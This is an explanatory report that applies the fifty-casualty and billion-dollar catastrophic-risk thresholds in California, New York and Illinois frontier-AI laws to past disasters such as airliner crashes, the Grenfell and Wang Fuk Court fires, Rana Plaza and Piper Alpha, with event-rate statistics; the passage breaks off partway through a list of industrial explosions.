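# Which past technological disasters would cross fifty-death and billion-dollar thresholds

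## The statutory figures and how to apply them to past disasters

Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois enacted laws on frontier AI, meaning the models that take the most computing power to train. The central term in these laws is "catastrophic risk", and all three set the same minimum thresholds for it: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damaged or lost, in a single incident. AI's accident record is too short to show whether an event of that size is ordinary or rare, but investigators, insurers and courts have recorded the deaths and financial losses from airliner crashes, refinery explosions, oil spills and blackouts for decades. Those records make it possible to judge how high the thresholds are.

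### What the statutes count

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of her state's law, the RAISE Act, on March 27, 2026, according to the client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on July 6, 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027, and many of the Illinois duties begin a year later.

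A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If such a risk causes harm, any frontier developer must report it to the state within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. Some reporting duties apply far below the statutory figures. For example, a developer that loses control of a model must report it if anyone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.

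Section 22757.11(c) of California's act, quoted here from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a plain-text copy in an online archive of AI laws, defines catastrophic risk. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute to" either "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or more than a billion dollars in "damage to, or loss of, property". In either case, the harm must arise from a single incident. The definition also lists kinds of conduct by the model, such as expert-level help with a weapon or an unsupervised cyberattack. Comparisons with past disasters have to leave these out because no older technology was capable of them.

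The act requires death or serious injury to **more than 50 people**, so exactly 50 is not enough. Deaths and serious injuries are added together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would cross the threshold, as would 51 serious injuries with no deaths. The act does not define "serious injury", or the terms "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury" that it uses elsewhere, and it does not rank the three. It is therefore unclear whether a night in hospital for smoke inhalation counts as a serious injury, and this can decide whether a fire with few deaths crosses the threshold.

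The text is clearer about **damage to, or loss of, property**. Property means "tangible or intangible property", which plausibly includes data and software as well as buildings. Theft is among the listed kinds of conduct, so stolen money must count as lost property. Under section 22757.16, a fall in the value of equity does not count, even if a company's share price collapses after an accident. The definition does not mention clean-up, fines, compensation or lost sales, which often make up most of the reported cost of an industrial disaster. The natural reading of "damage to, or loss of, property" leaves most of them out.

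**A single incident.** The act does not define this term either. In July 2025 the bill still read "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing that month. The final text drops "scheme, or course of conduct". A court would probably infer that the legislature no longer wanted a string of linked events to count as one, which matters for cases such as the Boeing 737 MAX, where one design flaw led to two crashes. But section 5 requires judges to construe the act liberally to serve its purposes, so a judge could still treat closely linked events as one incident.

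A court would probably apply the single-incident requirement to deaths as well as to property damage. A lawyer could argue that it limits only the property figure, because the words come at the end of a long sentence, straight after "property". But the list of model conduct depends on the same words, so on that reading any 51 deaths to which a model contributed would qualify, whatever the model had done.

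**Material contribution.** The model need not be the only cause of the harm, or even the main one. The legislature excluded harm from a model combined with other software where the model "did not materially contribute", which repeats the phrase without explaining it. New York's legislators added that a large developer can still argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible. Most disasters have several causes. A wildfire may result from a failed power line, a dry season and a strong wind, and a crash from a faulty sensor and a crew that misreads it. For older technologies, the test is whether the technology was a substantial cause, even if there were others.

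New York and Illinois adopted the same figures in nearly the same words. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both use California's definition of property and the equity exclusion, and neither defines serious injury or single incident. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, described the state's law as modelled on the other two. Earlier bills had different thresholds. California's bill of July 2025 used more than 100 people, New York's original bill used 100 or more, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, and SB 1047, the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, used $500 million.

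Summaries of the laws often get the test slightly wrong, which is a reason to work from the statutes. Both the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* and Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* use "50 or more people", which would wrongly include a disaster with exactly 50 victims. Both also refer to a billion dollars in "damages", the legal term for money a court awards, which can cover pain, lost earnings and much else besides property. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has the right figures but replaces "will materially contribute to" with "could cause", which changes both the required likelihood and the causal link. In the synopsis of the committee's later analysis, *SB 53* (September 2025), legislative staff shortened the test to "more than 50 deaths", leaving out injuries.

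Who will settle the open terms depends on the state. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules implementing the act and could define "serious injury". California's act authorises regulations only to recognise federal incident-reporting rules as a substitute for the state's, so a judge will more likely decide what "single incident" means there, either in a penalty suit by the Attorney General or in a suit by a whistleblower who claims to have warned of a catastrophic risk.

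### Four scores for a past disaster

The statutes define a risk rather than a past event. A plant explosion that killed 60 people illustrates harm above the fifty-death figure, but it doesn't show whether the risk from a given AI model is foreseeable and material. None of the three laws attaches a probability to those words. The historical record can test the size of the figures, but estimating how likely AI is to cause harm on that scale requires other evidence.

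A single yes or no is too coarse even for a disaster's size, because records of old disasters rarely contain exactly what the statutes count. Newspapers and official reports nearly always give the number of dead. They are less consistent about serious injuries, and they tend to give one overall cost that includes property damage without listing it separately. Four scores keep these figures apart. The scores can differ widely, as in an invented example where an explosion at a chemical plant kills 14 people and seriously injures 60. It destroys $300 million worth of plant and nearby houses. The owner then spends $250 million on clean-up, $400 million on compensation and $150 million on fines, and loses $200 million in output.

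| Score | What crosses it | The invented explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Death line | More than 50 deaths | 14: does not cross |
| Casualty line | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, counted together | 74: crosses |
| Property line | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property, without equity | $300 million: does not cross |
| Total cost | More than $1 billion in all reported costs | $1.3 billion: crosses |

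This explosion is large enough under the statutes only because of the number of people injured. If 40 of the 60 had gone home the same evening with minor burns, the casualty count would fall to 34 and the explosion would cross neither statutory line, despite a reported cost well over a billion dollars. If the owner's shares had also lost $4 billion, that loss would not enter any of the four scores. The statutes don't count it as property damage, and adding it to total cost would count the fines and compensation twice, since the shares would have fallen partly because investors expected the company to pay them.

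The statutory tests are the casualty and property damage thresholds. Deaths and total cost are useful mainly for bounding those two figures. Every death is also a casualty, so a disaster that crosses the death threshold always crosses the casualty threshold, while one that doesn't may still cross the casualty threshold because of injuries. Property damage is part of total cost, so if the total is below a billion dollars, property damage is too. If the total is above a billion, a breakdown is needed to tell whether property damage alone exceeds that amount.

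The statutory phrase "the death of" more than 50 people does not distinguish between identifiable and statistical deaths. An identifiable death is the death of a particular person that can be traced to the event. A statistical death appears only in an estimated increase in deaths across a population, so nobody can name the victim.

### Dollars of different years

None of the three legislatures tied the billion dollars to a price index. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but it is not required to review the definition of catastrophic risk. In New York and Illinois, the responsible agencies must publish yearly reports, beginning in 2028 and 2029 respectively, that may recommend updates to the law. Unless legislators raise the threshold, inflation will reduce its real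 value. At 3% annual inflation, a billion dollars will buy about half as much in 23 years as it does now.

For past disasters the problem runs the other way, because old losses look small in the money of their time. The remedy is to restate them in constant dollars, that is, at the prices of one chosen year:

loss today = loss then × (price index today ÷ price index then)

If an accident destroyed $450 million of property when the price index stood at 100, and the index now stands at 250, the loss in constant dollars is $1.125 billion. The accident did not reach a billion dollars when it happened, but an identical one today would, and that is what matters under a law in force now. The adjustment accounts only for price changes, not for any additional houses or factories that might stand in the same place today.

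### Event rates

Whether events above a line are routine or rare is a question about the event rate, the average number of such events per year. Twelve events in 20 years give a rate of 0.6. A rate is not a probability (it can exceed 1), but it yields one under a simple model in which events happen independently and at a steady average pace. Cut the year into n short slices, each with a chance of rate/n of containing an event. The chance that every slice is empty is (1 − rate/n)^n, and as the slices get shorter this approaches e^(−rate), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one event in the year is whatever remains:

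P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−rate)

For a period of t years the exponent becomes −rate × t.

| Events per year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 99% |
| 1 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 95% | over 99.9% |

If a kind of disaster happens once a year on average, more than a third of years will still have none, so one quiet year is weak evidence that it has become rare. At low rates, the probability of at least one event in a year almost equals the yearly rate. Unlike probabilities, rates for separate kinds of disaster can be added. If explosions above a threshold occur at 0.5 a year and ship sinkings at 0.3, the two together occur at 0.8 a year, and the chance of at least one in a year is 55%.

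Rates estimated from only a few events are uncertain. The usual margin on a count is roughly its square root, so four events in 20 years give a rate of 0.2 a year, plus or minus 0.1. A record of no events in 20 years cannot confidently exclude a rate of 0.15 a year, or about one event every seven years, because at that rate 20 years would still pass without an event about 5% of the time.

The model's assumptions that events are independent and occur at a steady rate can also fail. Events that share a cause are not independent, so two accidents from the same defect give less information about the underlying rate than two unrelated ones. Where engineers and regulators have made a technology safer, a fifty-year average overstates today's rate, so the estimate has to use only recent years, even though they contain fewer events.

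## How often airliner crashes kill more than fifty people

Airliner crashes are the easiest disasters to check against the fifty-death threshold, because each is plainly a single incident and the airline has a list of everyone on board. From 2016 to 2025, 17 civil airliner accidents each killed more than 50 people. That average of 1.7 a year implies about an 82% chance of at least one in any given year.

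### The count by decade

Since the 1920s, 566 aircraft accidents and attacks have killed at least 50 people. Excluding the 24 that killed exactly 50 leaves 542 above the threshold. These include air force transports, bombings, hijackings and shootdowns, which the table counts separately because they are poor evidence of how often ordinary commercial flights crash. Flights by an air force or navy count as military, but a collision between an airliner and a military aircraft counts as civil. Some cases are doubtful, such as airlines run by air forces, but reclassifying them would change no decade's civil total by more than about three.

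| Period | Civil accidents with more than 50 deaths | Military flights, bombings, hijackings and shootdowns with more than 50 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 84 | 14 |
| 1970s | 98 | 15 |
| 1980s | 58 | 29 |
| 1990s | 68 | 23 |
| 2000s | 49 | 10 |
| 2010s | 23 | 9 |
| 2020 to early October 2026 | 8 | 6 |

In the 1970s, civil crashes that killed more than fifty people happened almost ten times a year. The steepest fall has come since the mid-1990s, from 59 such crashes in 1996–2005 to 31 in 2006–2015 and 17 in 2016–2025. The last drop, about 45%, is close to the trend for fatal accidents of every size. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports that fatal jet accidents fell by about half between the same two decades, while departures grew by 22%.

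Because traffic has grown, large crashes have fallen more per flight than per year. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* reports that Western-built jets made 8.3 million flights in 1975 and 35.2 million in 2025. Large civil crashes averaged 5.9 a year from 1970 to 2019, more than three times the present rate.

### Year by year since 2016

| Year | Civil accidents with more than 50 deaths | Other aircraft losses with more than 50 deaths |
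|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3: LaMia 2933 (71), EgyptAir 804 (66), Flydubai 981 (62) | Russian military Tu-154 (92) |
| 2017 | None | Myanmar military transport (122) |
| 2018 | 5: Lion Air 610 (189), Cubana 972 (112), Saratov 703 (71), Iran Aseman 3704 (66), US-Bangla 211 (51) | Algerian military transport (257) |
| 2019 | 1: Ethiopian 302 (157) | None |
| 2020 | 1: Pakistan International 8303 (98) | Ukraine International 752, shot down (176) |
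| 2021 | 1: Sriwijaya 182 (62) | Philippine military transport (53) |
| 2022 | 1: China Eastern 5735 (132) | None |
| 2023 | 1: Yeti 691 (72) | Malian military transport (about 140, unconfirmed) |
| 2024 | 2: Jeju Air 2216 (179), Voepass 2283 (62) | Russian military transport, shot down (74) |
| 2025 | 2: Air India 171 (260), PSA 5342 (67) | Airliner attacked on the ground in Sudan (54) |
| 2026, to early October | None | Colombian military transport (69) |

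The square-root margin on 17 events is about four, so the rate is roughly 1.3 to 2.1 a year. That gives a 73% to 88% chance of at least one large crash in a year. All of the ten years except 2017 had at least one.

The yearly counts also fit a model in which crashes happen independently at a steady rate. Under this model, the variance of the yearly counts, a measure of their spread, should equal their average, and the two are close, at 2.0 and 1.7. Even the five crashes of 2018 are not very surprising, because at this rate about one decade in four would contain a year with five or more. The fit isn't perfect, because the Lion Air and Ethiopian crashes shared a design flaw and so weren't independent.

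No airliner accident in 2026 had killed more than fifty people by early October. The only military crash to do so was that of a Colombian Air Force C-130, which came down after take-off from Puerto Leguízamo on March 23, killing 69 people. If airliner crashes this deadly happen 1.7 times a year on average, the chance of having none in nine months is about 27%.

### Rare per flight, common per year

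The *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade association, reports an average of 36.9 million commercial flights a year from 2016 to 2025, counting both jets and turboprops. Seventeen crashes in those 369 million flights is one for every 22 million. A passenger can reasonably ignore a risk that small, but over the 38.7 million flights airlines made in 2025, the same risk per flight produces almost two large crashes a year.

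Most fatal airliner accidents kill far fewer than 50 people. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) uses the foundation's Aviation Safety Network database, which covers aircraft certified to carry more than 14 passengers. It lists 12 fatal airliner accidents in 2025 and an average of 11.8 a year over the previous five years. That makes about 71 fatal accidents from 2020 to 2025, of which eight, or about one in nine, killed more than 50 people. Those eight account for most of the deaths. In 2024, the Jeju Air and Voepass crashes killed 241 of the 268 people who died aboard airliners.

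The state laws on AI apply to individual developers, so the rate for one manufacturer is a closer comparison than the rate for the whole industry. Boeing built the aircraft in eight of the 17 crashes, or 0.8 a year, which gives a 55% chance of at least one in a year. This rate largely reflects the size of Boeing's fleet, which by the company's own count has made 62% of all jet departures since 1959. It also includes crashes whether or not the aircraft's design contributed to them.

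The causes of a crash can be hard to separate. On December 29, 2024, Jeju Air Flight 2216, a Boeing 737, hit birds as it approached Muan, South Korea. It landed on its belly, ran off the end of the runway and struck a concrete-reinforced embankment that held navigation antennas, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. The birds, the crew's decisions, the aircraft and the embankment could all have contributed materially to the deaths. IATA found that airport facilities contributed to 16% of accidents in 2025, and that rigid obstacles near runways had probably turned some survivable accidents into fatal ones.

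### How counting rules change the answer

Air India 171, a Boeing 787, crashed shortly after take-off from Ahmedabad on June 12, 2025, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. It was the deadliest airliner accident in more than a decade, but it is missing from two of the best-known accident summaries.

Boeing leaves the crash out because, when its summary went to press, an expert group at the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, had classified it as "unknown or undetermined". Airbus attributes the crash to a loss of engine thrust but excludes it until investigators establish the cause of that loss, because Airbus's definition of an accident rules out sabotage, terrorism, military action and suicide. IATA and the Flight Safety Foundation include the crash.

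| Source for 2025 | Fatal accidents | Deaths on board | Other deaths | Crashes with more than 50 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | 3 | 67 | 16 | 1 |
| IATA | 8 | 394 | 35 | 2 |
| Flight Safety Foundation | 12 | 420 | 33 | 2 |

IATA and the foundation still differ by 24 deaths in total, partly because they cover different aircraft. The foundation's database includes some old piston-engined airliners, while IATA excludes these and anything lighter than 5,700 kilograms. They also classify victims differently. On January 29, 2025, PSA 5342, a regional jet, collided with a US Army helicopter near Washington, killing all 64 people on the jet and the helicopter's crew of three. IATA counts the three soldiers as "other" deaths, while the foundation's corresponding column covers only people on the ground. Both sources give the same tolls for the two large crashes, so the disagreement does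 not affect how many crashes passed fifty deaths.

Over the whole decade, the rules for which crashes to count matter more. Boeing's summary covers only jets above 60,000 pounds and leaves out those built in the former Soviet Union and China. Those rules remove four turboprops and a Russian-operated Antonov from the 17 crashes. Excluding Air India 171 as well leaves at most 11, or 1.1 a year. Adding military flights and attacks to the 17 instead gives 25, or 2.5 a year.

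| Rule for 2016–2025 | Events | Events per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Western-built jets, without Air India 171 | 11 at most | 1.1 | 67% |
| All civil airliner accidents | 17 | 1.7 | 82% |
| Military flights and attacks included | 25 | 2.5 | 92% |

The middle row best fits the question here. Turboprops belong in the count because crashes of small airliners can kill more than 50 people, as the Yeti Airlines and Voepass crashes did. The count should exclude military transports, which fly under different safety rules and sometimes in war zones, and shootdowns, which aren't caused by a failure of the airliner.

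Air India 171 belongs in the count of deaths because the laws do not exclude deaths whose cause is still unknown. But Boeing's reason for omitting it would also matter under the laws, because a state could not show that a model had materially contributed to a disaster until its cause was known. For airliners that can take years. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, investigators had released final reports on only about 41% of the fatal accidents of 2020 to 2024.

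### Crashes at the edge of the line

Two American crashes fell just short of killing more than fifty people. On August 27, 2006, the crew of Comair 5191 tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky. The runway was too short, and the crash killed 49 of the 50 people on board. On February 12, 2009, Colgan Air 3407 stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York, and fell on a house. The crash killed all 49 people on board and one man in the house, bringing the toll to 50.

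Neither crash crosses the death threshold or the casualty threshold. Comair's only survivor, the first officer, was seriously injured, which brings the total of dead and seriously injured to 50, one short of crossing the casualty threshold. Colgan's total is also 50, because the people who escaped from the house near Buffalo had minor injuries.

The "50 or more" wording in some summaries of the laws would include Colgan 3407 and Tatarstan Airlines 363, which crashed at Kazan, Russia, in 2013. Each crash killed 50 people. The wording would not change the count for 2016 to 2025, because no crash in that decade killed exactly 50. US-Bangla 211 killed 51 at Kathmandu in 2018, and a turboprop crash in Russia killed 48 in 2025.

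US aviation rules specify how soon after an accident a death must occur to be counted and which injuries are serious, while the AI laws leave both questions open. Under the aviation rules, a death counts if it occurs within 30 days of the accident. An injury is serious if, among other things, it keeps the victim in hospital for more than 48 hours or breaks any bone other than a finger, a toe or the nose. When Asiana 214 struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco in 2013, three passengers died and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US crashes, counted 49 people with serious injuries. The combined total of 52 deaths and serious injuries exceeds the casualty threshold of fifty.

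The rate of 1.7 a year is therefore a minimum for crashes that cross the casualty threshold, and injury records are too incomplete to give a firmer figure.

### Why ordinary crashes miss the property line

The same crashes destroy far less than a billion dollars in property. Boeing's last published list price for the 787-8, the model that crashed at Ahmedabad, was about $250 million. Airlines usually pay much less than list price, and the aircraft was more than ten years old. The Airbus A380, the most expensive airliner ever sold in quantity, had a list price of about $446 million, so even two new A380s destroyed in a collision would be worth less than a billion dollars.

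Damage on the ground rarely adds enough to bring property losses to a billion dollars. Air India 171 hit buildings at a medical college, and the cargo plane that crashed at Louisville, Kentucky, in November 2025 struck a warehouse. Buildings of either kind are worth far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars still needed. A crash can reach the property threshold only if the aircraft destroys something far more valuable than itself, as the hijacked airliners did at the World Trade Center in 2001.

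The airline industry's own threshold for damage is much lower than the billion dollars in the AI laws. IATA treats an event without deaths as an accident if the aircraft is a write-off, or if structural repairs cost more than $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower. It has not adjusted the $1 million for inflation since 2005, and it acknowledges that less severe accidents now qualify as a result. The same will happen under the AI laws, because their billion-dollar threshold isn't indexed to inflation either.

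## Fires, building collapses and explosions that kill dozens or hundreds

Few people usually survive an airliner crash that kills more than fifty, so adding serious injuries to the deaths changes the total little. Fires, collapses and explosions on the ground often leave many survivors with burns or crushed limbs, and some wreck property far beyond the site. Like crashes, they are easy to treat as single incidents, because each happens in one place over a few hours or days. Sixteen well-known cases since 1981 show how often the four scores give different results.

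### Nightclub fires and the words "or serious injury"

At 1:26 a.m. on January 1, 2026, a fire broke out at Le Constellation, a bar in the Swiss ski resort of Crans-Montana. Prosecutors think sparklers attached to champagne bottles ignited acoustic foam on the ceiling. The fire killed 41 people and injured 115, according to Swissinfo's *Crans-Montana memorial ceremony planned for January 1*. The death toll is ten below the 51 needed to cross the fifty-death threshold.

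Only ten of the 115 injuries need to be serious for the fire to cross the casualty line, and hospitals initially treated 83 people for severe burns. Together with the deaths, that makes more than 120 casualties, so the fire crosses the line under any plausible definition of "serious injury". One survivor described in Blick's *«Es ist hart»: Überlebende über Inferno von Crans-Montana* had burns over 60% of her body, had 25 operations and lost four fingers. Another woke up in mid-March, after his parents had spent three months not knowing whether he would live.

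The casualty line has a practical advantage when victims die late, because it counts deaths and serious injuries together. The Crans-Montana toll stood at 40 dead and 116 injured until one of the injured died on January 31, which made it 41 and 115 but left the total at 156. A death count needs a cut-off, such as the 30-day rule in US aviation, and whether a disaster crosses a death threshold can depend on that cut-off when the toll is close.

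Two earlier New Year's Eve fires fell much further short of fifty deaths. Shortly after midnight on January 1, 2001, a sparkler ignited Christmas decorations at a café in Volendam, in the Netherlands, killing 14 people and leaving about 200 with serious burns. At the Switel Hotel in Antwerp in 1994, burning party decorations killed 15 people and severely injured 164. Each fire caused more than three times the threshold number of casualties, but a list of disasters with more than fifty deaths would omit both.

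Similar fires have also crossed the fifty-death threshold. On February 20, 2003, a band's fireworks ignited polyurethane foam on the walls of the Station, a nightclub in West Warwick, Rhode Island. Investigators from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that conditions near the dance floor became unsurvivable within about 90 seconds. Many people headed for the front door, where they had entered, and the crush blocked it. The fire killed 100 people and injured more than 200. On March 16, 2025, sparks from indoor fireworks ignited the ceiling of the Pulse nightclub in Kočani, North Macedonia. That fire killed 63 people and injured about 200.

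In four fires in different places, a sparkler or firework ignited a flammable ceiling or wall covering in a crowded room, killing 14, 41, 63 and 100 people. The death toll depended on the size of the crowd, the exits and how quickly people moved. All four fires cross the casualty threshold, but only two cross the fifty-death threshold.

None of these fires came close to a billion dollars in property damage, because the buildings were bars and clubs. Total costs are also low where figures exist. The companies and public bodies that families sued over the Station fire paid about $176 million in settlements. No comparable total exists yet for Crans-Montana, where costs would need to average more than $6 million for each person killed or injured to reach a billion dollars.

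### Grenfell Tower: how a kitchen fire killed 72 people

Grenfell Tower was a 24-storey block of social housing in west London. British tower blocks rely on compartmentation, in which concrete walls and floors and fire-resisting doors should contain a fire in the flat where it starts until firefighters put it out. Fire services therefore tell people in the other flats to stay where they are, which keeps corridors and stairs clear for crews and stops residents from walking into smoke unnecessarily.

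Shortly before 1 a.m. on June 14, 2017, an electrical fault started a fire in a fridge-freezer in a fourth-floor kitchen. Firefighters put out the kitchen fire, but flames had already spread into the outside wall.

During a refurbishment that finished in 2016, contractors had covered the concrete with combustible insulation and, across a narrow gap, cladding panels. Each panel had two thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that releases about as much heat as the same weight of petrol. Heat from the kitchen softened the plastic surround of the new window, which let the fire into the gap. The gap drew the flames upwards like a chimney, and barriers that should have blocked the gap were missing or badly fitted. Flames reached the top of the tower, nineteen floors above, about half an hour after the first emergency call. They then spread sideways around the roof line,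 and burning plastic ran down and lit panels below.

The fire then re-entered flats through their windows, on many floors at almost the same time. The advice to stay put depended on compartmentation, which had now failed, but the London Fire Brigade kept giving that advice until after 2:30 a.m. The public inquiry concluded that commanders should have ordered an evacuation between 1:30 and 1:50, while most people could still use the only staircase. Smoke later filled the landings and the stairs, partly through flat doors that did not resist fire or did not close automatically.

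The Grenfell fire killed 72 people and injured 74, 20 of them seriously, for a total of 92 casualties, counting only deaths and serious injuries. It also illustrates material contribution. A fridge-freezer started the fire, but without the cladding it would probably have damaged only one flat. A court applying the ordinary meaning of the term would have little trouble finding that the appliance and the cladding both contributed materially.

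Published estimates of the property damage from the Grenfell Tower fire range from £200 million to £1 billion. The upper end, about $1.3 billion, would cross the billion-dollar threshold for property damage, but it is hard to believe for the building alone. The tower had about 130 flats, so £1 billion would mean nearly £8 million for each, and the local council had insured the whole building for around £20 million. In 2023 the Guardian added up spending on rehousing, the inquiry, legal fees, compensation and the site, and reached a total cost of nearly £1.2 billion, or about $1.5 billion.

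The fire also led owners and regulators to find combustible cladding on thousands of other British buildings. The government has pledged more than £5 billion to replace it, and estimates of the full cost range from £15 billion to £50 billion. This repair bill is poor evidence of harm "arising from" a single incident, because the fire did not damage those buildings and the defect was there before it. The same reason weakens the argument that flat owners suffered a loss of property because many could not sell.

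### Wang Fuk Court: what a burnt estate is worth

The fire at Wang Fuk Court in Hong Kong also climbed the outside of the buildings. On November 26, 2025, all eight of the estate's 31-storey towers were wrapped in bamboo scaffolding and netting for renovation. The judge-led inquiry found that a cigarette had probably ignited paper on a flat roof outside one tower. Netting that was not fire-resistant carried the flames up the walls, and polystyrene boards over the windows let them in. One column of flame climbed at up to ten metres a second, compared with about eight metres a minute at Grenfell. The fire spread to seven of the eight towers, and firefighters took about 43 hours to put it out.

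The people inside had little warning because an electrician had switched off the fire systems in all eight blocks while draining rooftop tanks, which disabled the alarms. The contractor had also cut openings for workers into the walls of the escape stairs, which destroyed the barrier between the stairs and the fire, according to The Standard's *Independent inquiry condemns contractor and consultant over deadly Wang Fuk Court fire*. In the second tower to catch fire, half of the 82 dead were in common areas, many of them overcome by smoke on the stairs.

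The Wang Fuk Court fire in Hong Kong killed 168 people, including one firefighter, and injured 79. According to the inquiry's figures in Khaleej Times' *Hong Kong leader apologises for deadly Wang Fuk Court fire* (2026), 114 of the dead were 65 or older. The inquiry put most of the blame on the main contractor and the engineering consultant, which face manslaughter charges, and some on four government bodies. The deaths alone far exceed the death and casualty thresholds.

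The billion-dollar threshold is harder to apply than the death threshold because each published figure measures something different. The table converts all Hong Kong dollar amounts at the rate given in China Daily (2026), HK$1 billion to $127.6 million.

| Figure | Hong Kong dollars | US dollars | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims settled by February 2026 | 510 million | 65 million | Includes about HK$60 million of life and other long-term insurance |
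| Limit of the estate's property policy | 2 billion | 255 million | The most the insurer would pay for property and fire damage |
| Government purchase of the seven burnt towers | 6.8 billion | 868 million | The owners' titles to their flats |
| Government purchase of all eight towers | 7.8 billion | 995 million | Adds the tower that did not burn |
| Purchase of all eight plus rental grants | 8.4 billion | 1.07 billion | Adds HK$300,000 for the owners of each of about 1,980 flats |

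The claims figure, from the Insurance Authority's *Around 85% of claims arising from the fire at Wang Fuk Court* (2026), understates the damage because it covers only what insurers had paid within ten weeks. A trade-press report from the days after the fire, listed on InsuranceAsia News' *Wang Fuk Court* page, suggested that the property claim on the estate could exceed $200 million. The policy limit, which RTHK (2025) took from owners' committee documents, fits that estimate, but it reflects the cover that owners chose to buy rather than the cost of rebuilding.

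The purchase price, about $500,000 for each flat in the seven burnt towers, is the best available upper bound on damage to the flats, because it also includes a share in the land. Even if the land were worth nothing, furniture and belongings would have to be worth another $76,000 per flat to bring the total to a billion dollars. Property damage at Wang Fuk Court is therefore very probably below the billion-dollar threshold.

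The total cost of the Wang Fuk Court fire just crosses the billion-dollar threshold. The figures for the largest items come from the Hong Kong government's *Government advances acquisition work of Wang Fuk Court at full speed*, a July 2026 press release that announced the last HK$1 billion of the purchase money and the rental grants. If the government had offered only grants and loans for repairs, or had left the undamaged tower out of the purchase, the reported cost would have been below a billion dollars.

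### Building collapses

Collapses kill the people in or under the structure and usually leave the neighbouring buildings standing. The original design for the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City hung two walkways, one directly below the other, from the same long steel rods. The fabricator replaced each long rod with two shorter ones, so the lower walkway hung from the beams of the upper walkway instead of from the roof. This roughly doubled the load on the connections under the upper walkway, which gave way on July 17, 1981, during a crowded dance in the lobby. The collapse killed 114 people and injured more than 200. Settlements and judgments came to about $140 million, or roughly $500 million at today's prices, and the physical damage was limited to a small part of the lobby.

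Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka in Bangladesh, housed several garment factories. Cracks appeared in it on April 23, 2013, and managers told workers to come in the next morning, when the building collapsed. The International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, counts at least 1,132 dead and more than 2,500 injured. The death toll was more than twenty times the fifty-death threshold, but the building and its sewing machines were worth a tiny fraction of a billion dollars, and the international compensation fund paid out about $30 million. Whether a disaster crosses the billion-dollar property threshold depends heavily on where it happens, because the same building would have cost far more to replace in New York.

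Part of Champlain Towers South, a twelve-storey seaside block of flats in Surfside, Florida, collapsed in the early hours of June 24, 2021. It killed 98 people and injured about 11 others, so the casualty total is at most about 109. In 2022 a judge approved a settlement of slightly more than $1 billion for the families of the dead and for the injured, but that compensation is not property damage. The owners of the flats received a separate sum of about $96 million for their lost property. The statutory property figure is close to that sum, about a tenth of the billion-dollar threshold. Surfside therefore does not cross the threshold, although some summaries mention a billion dollars in "damages".

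A dam holding waste from Vale's iron-ore mine at Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, failed on January 25, 2019. The mud buried the mine's offices and canteen at lunchtime, then reached farms, houses and a river. It killed 270 people. Few people caught in the mud survived, so including serious injuries adds little to the count.

Vale agreed in 2021 to pay 37.7 billion reais, about $7 billion at the time, in a settlement with the state. That puts the total cost far above the billion-dollar threshold, but the settlement includes environmental repair, payments to residents and public works such as roads. In its 2019 accounts, Vale wrote off about $235 million for the mine and its other dams of the same type. The value of the destroyed homes and farmland, and of the polluted river if a court treated it as property, lies somewhere between those figures, so it is unclear whether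 property damage at Brumadinho reached $1 billion.

### Explosions

An explosion can cross both the fifty-death and billion-dollar thresholds because the blast damages property owned by people with no connection to the site. The 1984 Bhopal gas leak did not involve such a blast, and its death toll is still disputed.

Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, is an exception because it had no neighbouring buildings to damage. An offshore platform is one of the few single objects expensive enough to cross the billion-dollar threshold for property damage. On July 6, 1988, workers started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and two connected platforms kept sending oil and gas towards the fire. The disaster killed 167 people, including two rescuers, and 61 people from the platform survived. Marsh, an insurance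 broker that keeps a list of the largest losses in the oil and gas industry, puts the property loss at about $1.8 billion in 2013 prices.

Four of the other explosions involved stored chemicals at a factory or port:

- On September 21, 2001, about 300 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser ingredient, exploded at the AZF factory in Toulouse. The explosion killed 31 people and injured about 2,500. It also damaged tens of thousands of homes. French insurers estimated the loss at €1.5 billion to €2.3 billion, or roughly $1.4 billion to $2.1 billion at the time.
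- On August 12, 2015, a warehouse of hazardous goods exploded at the port of Tianjin in China. The explosion killed 173 people, counting eight who were never found, and China's State Council listed 58 of the 798 injured as serious cases. The blasts destroyed or damaged more than 12,000 cars and 7,500 containers.
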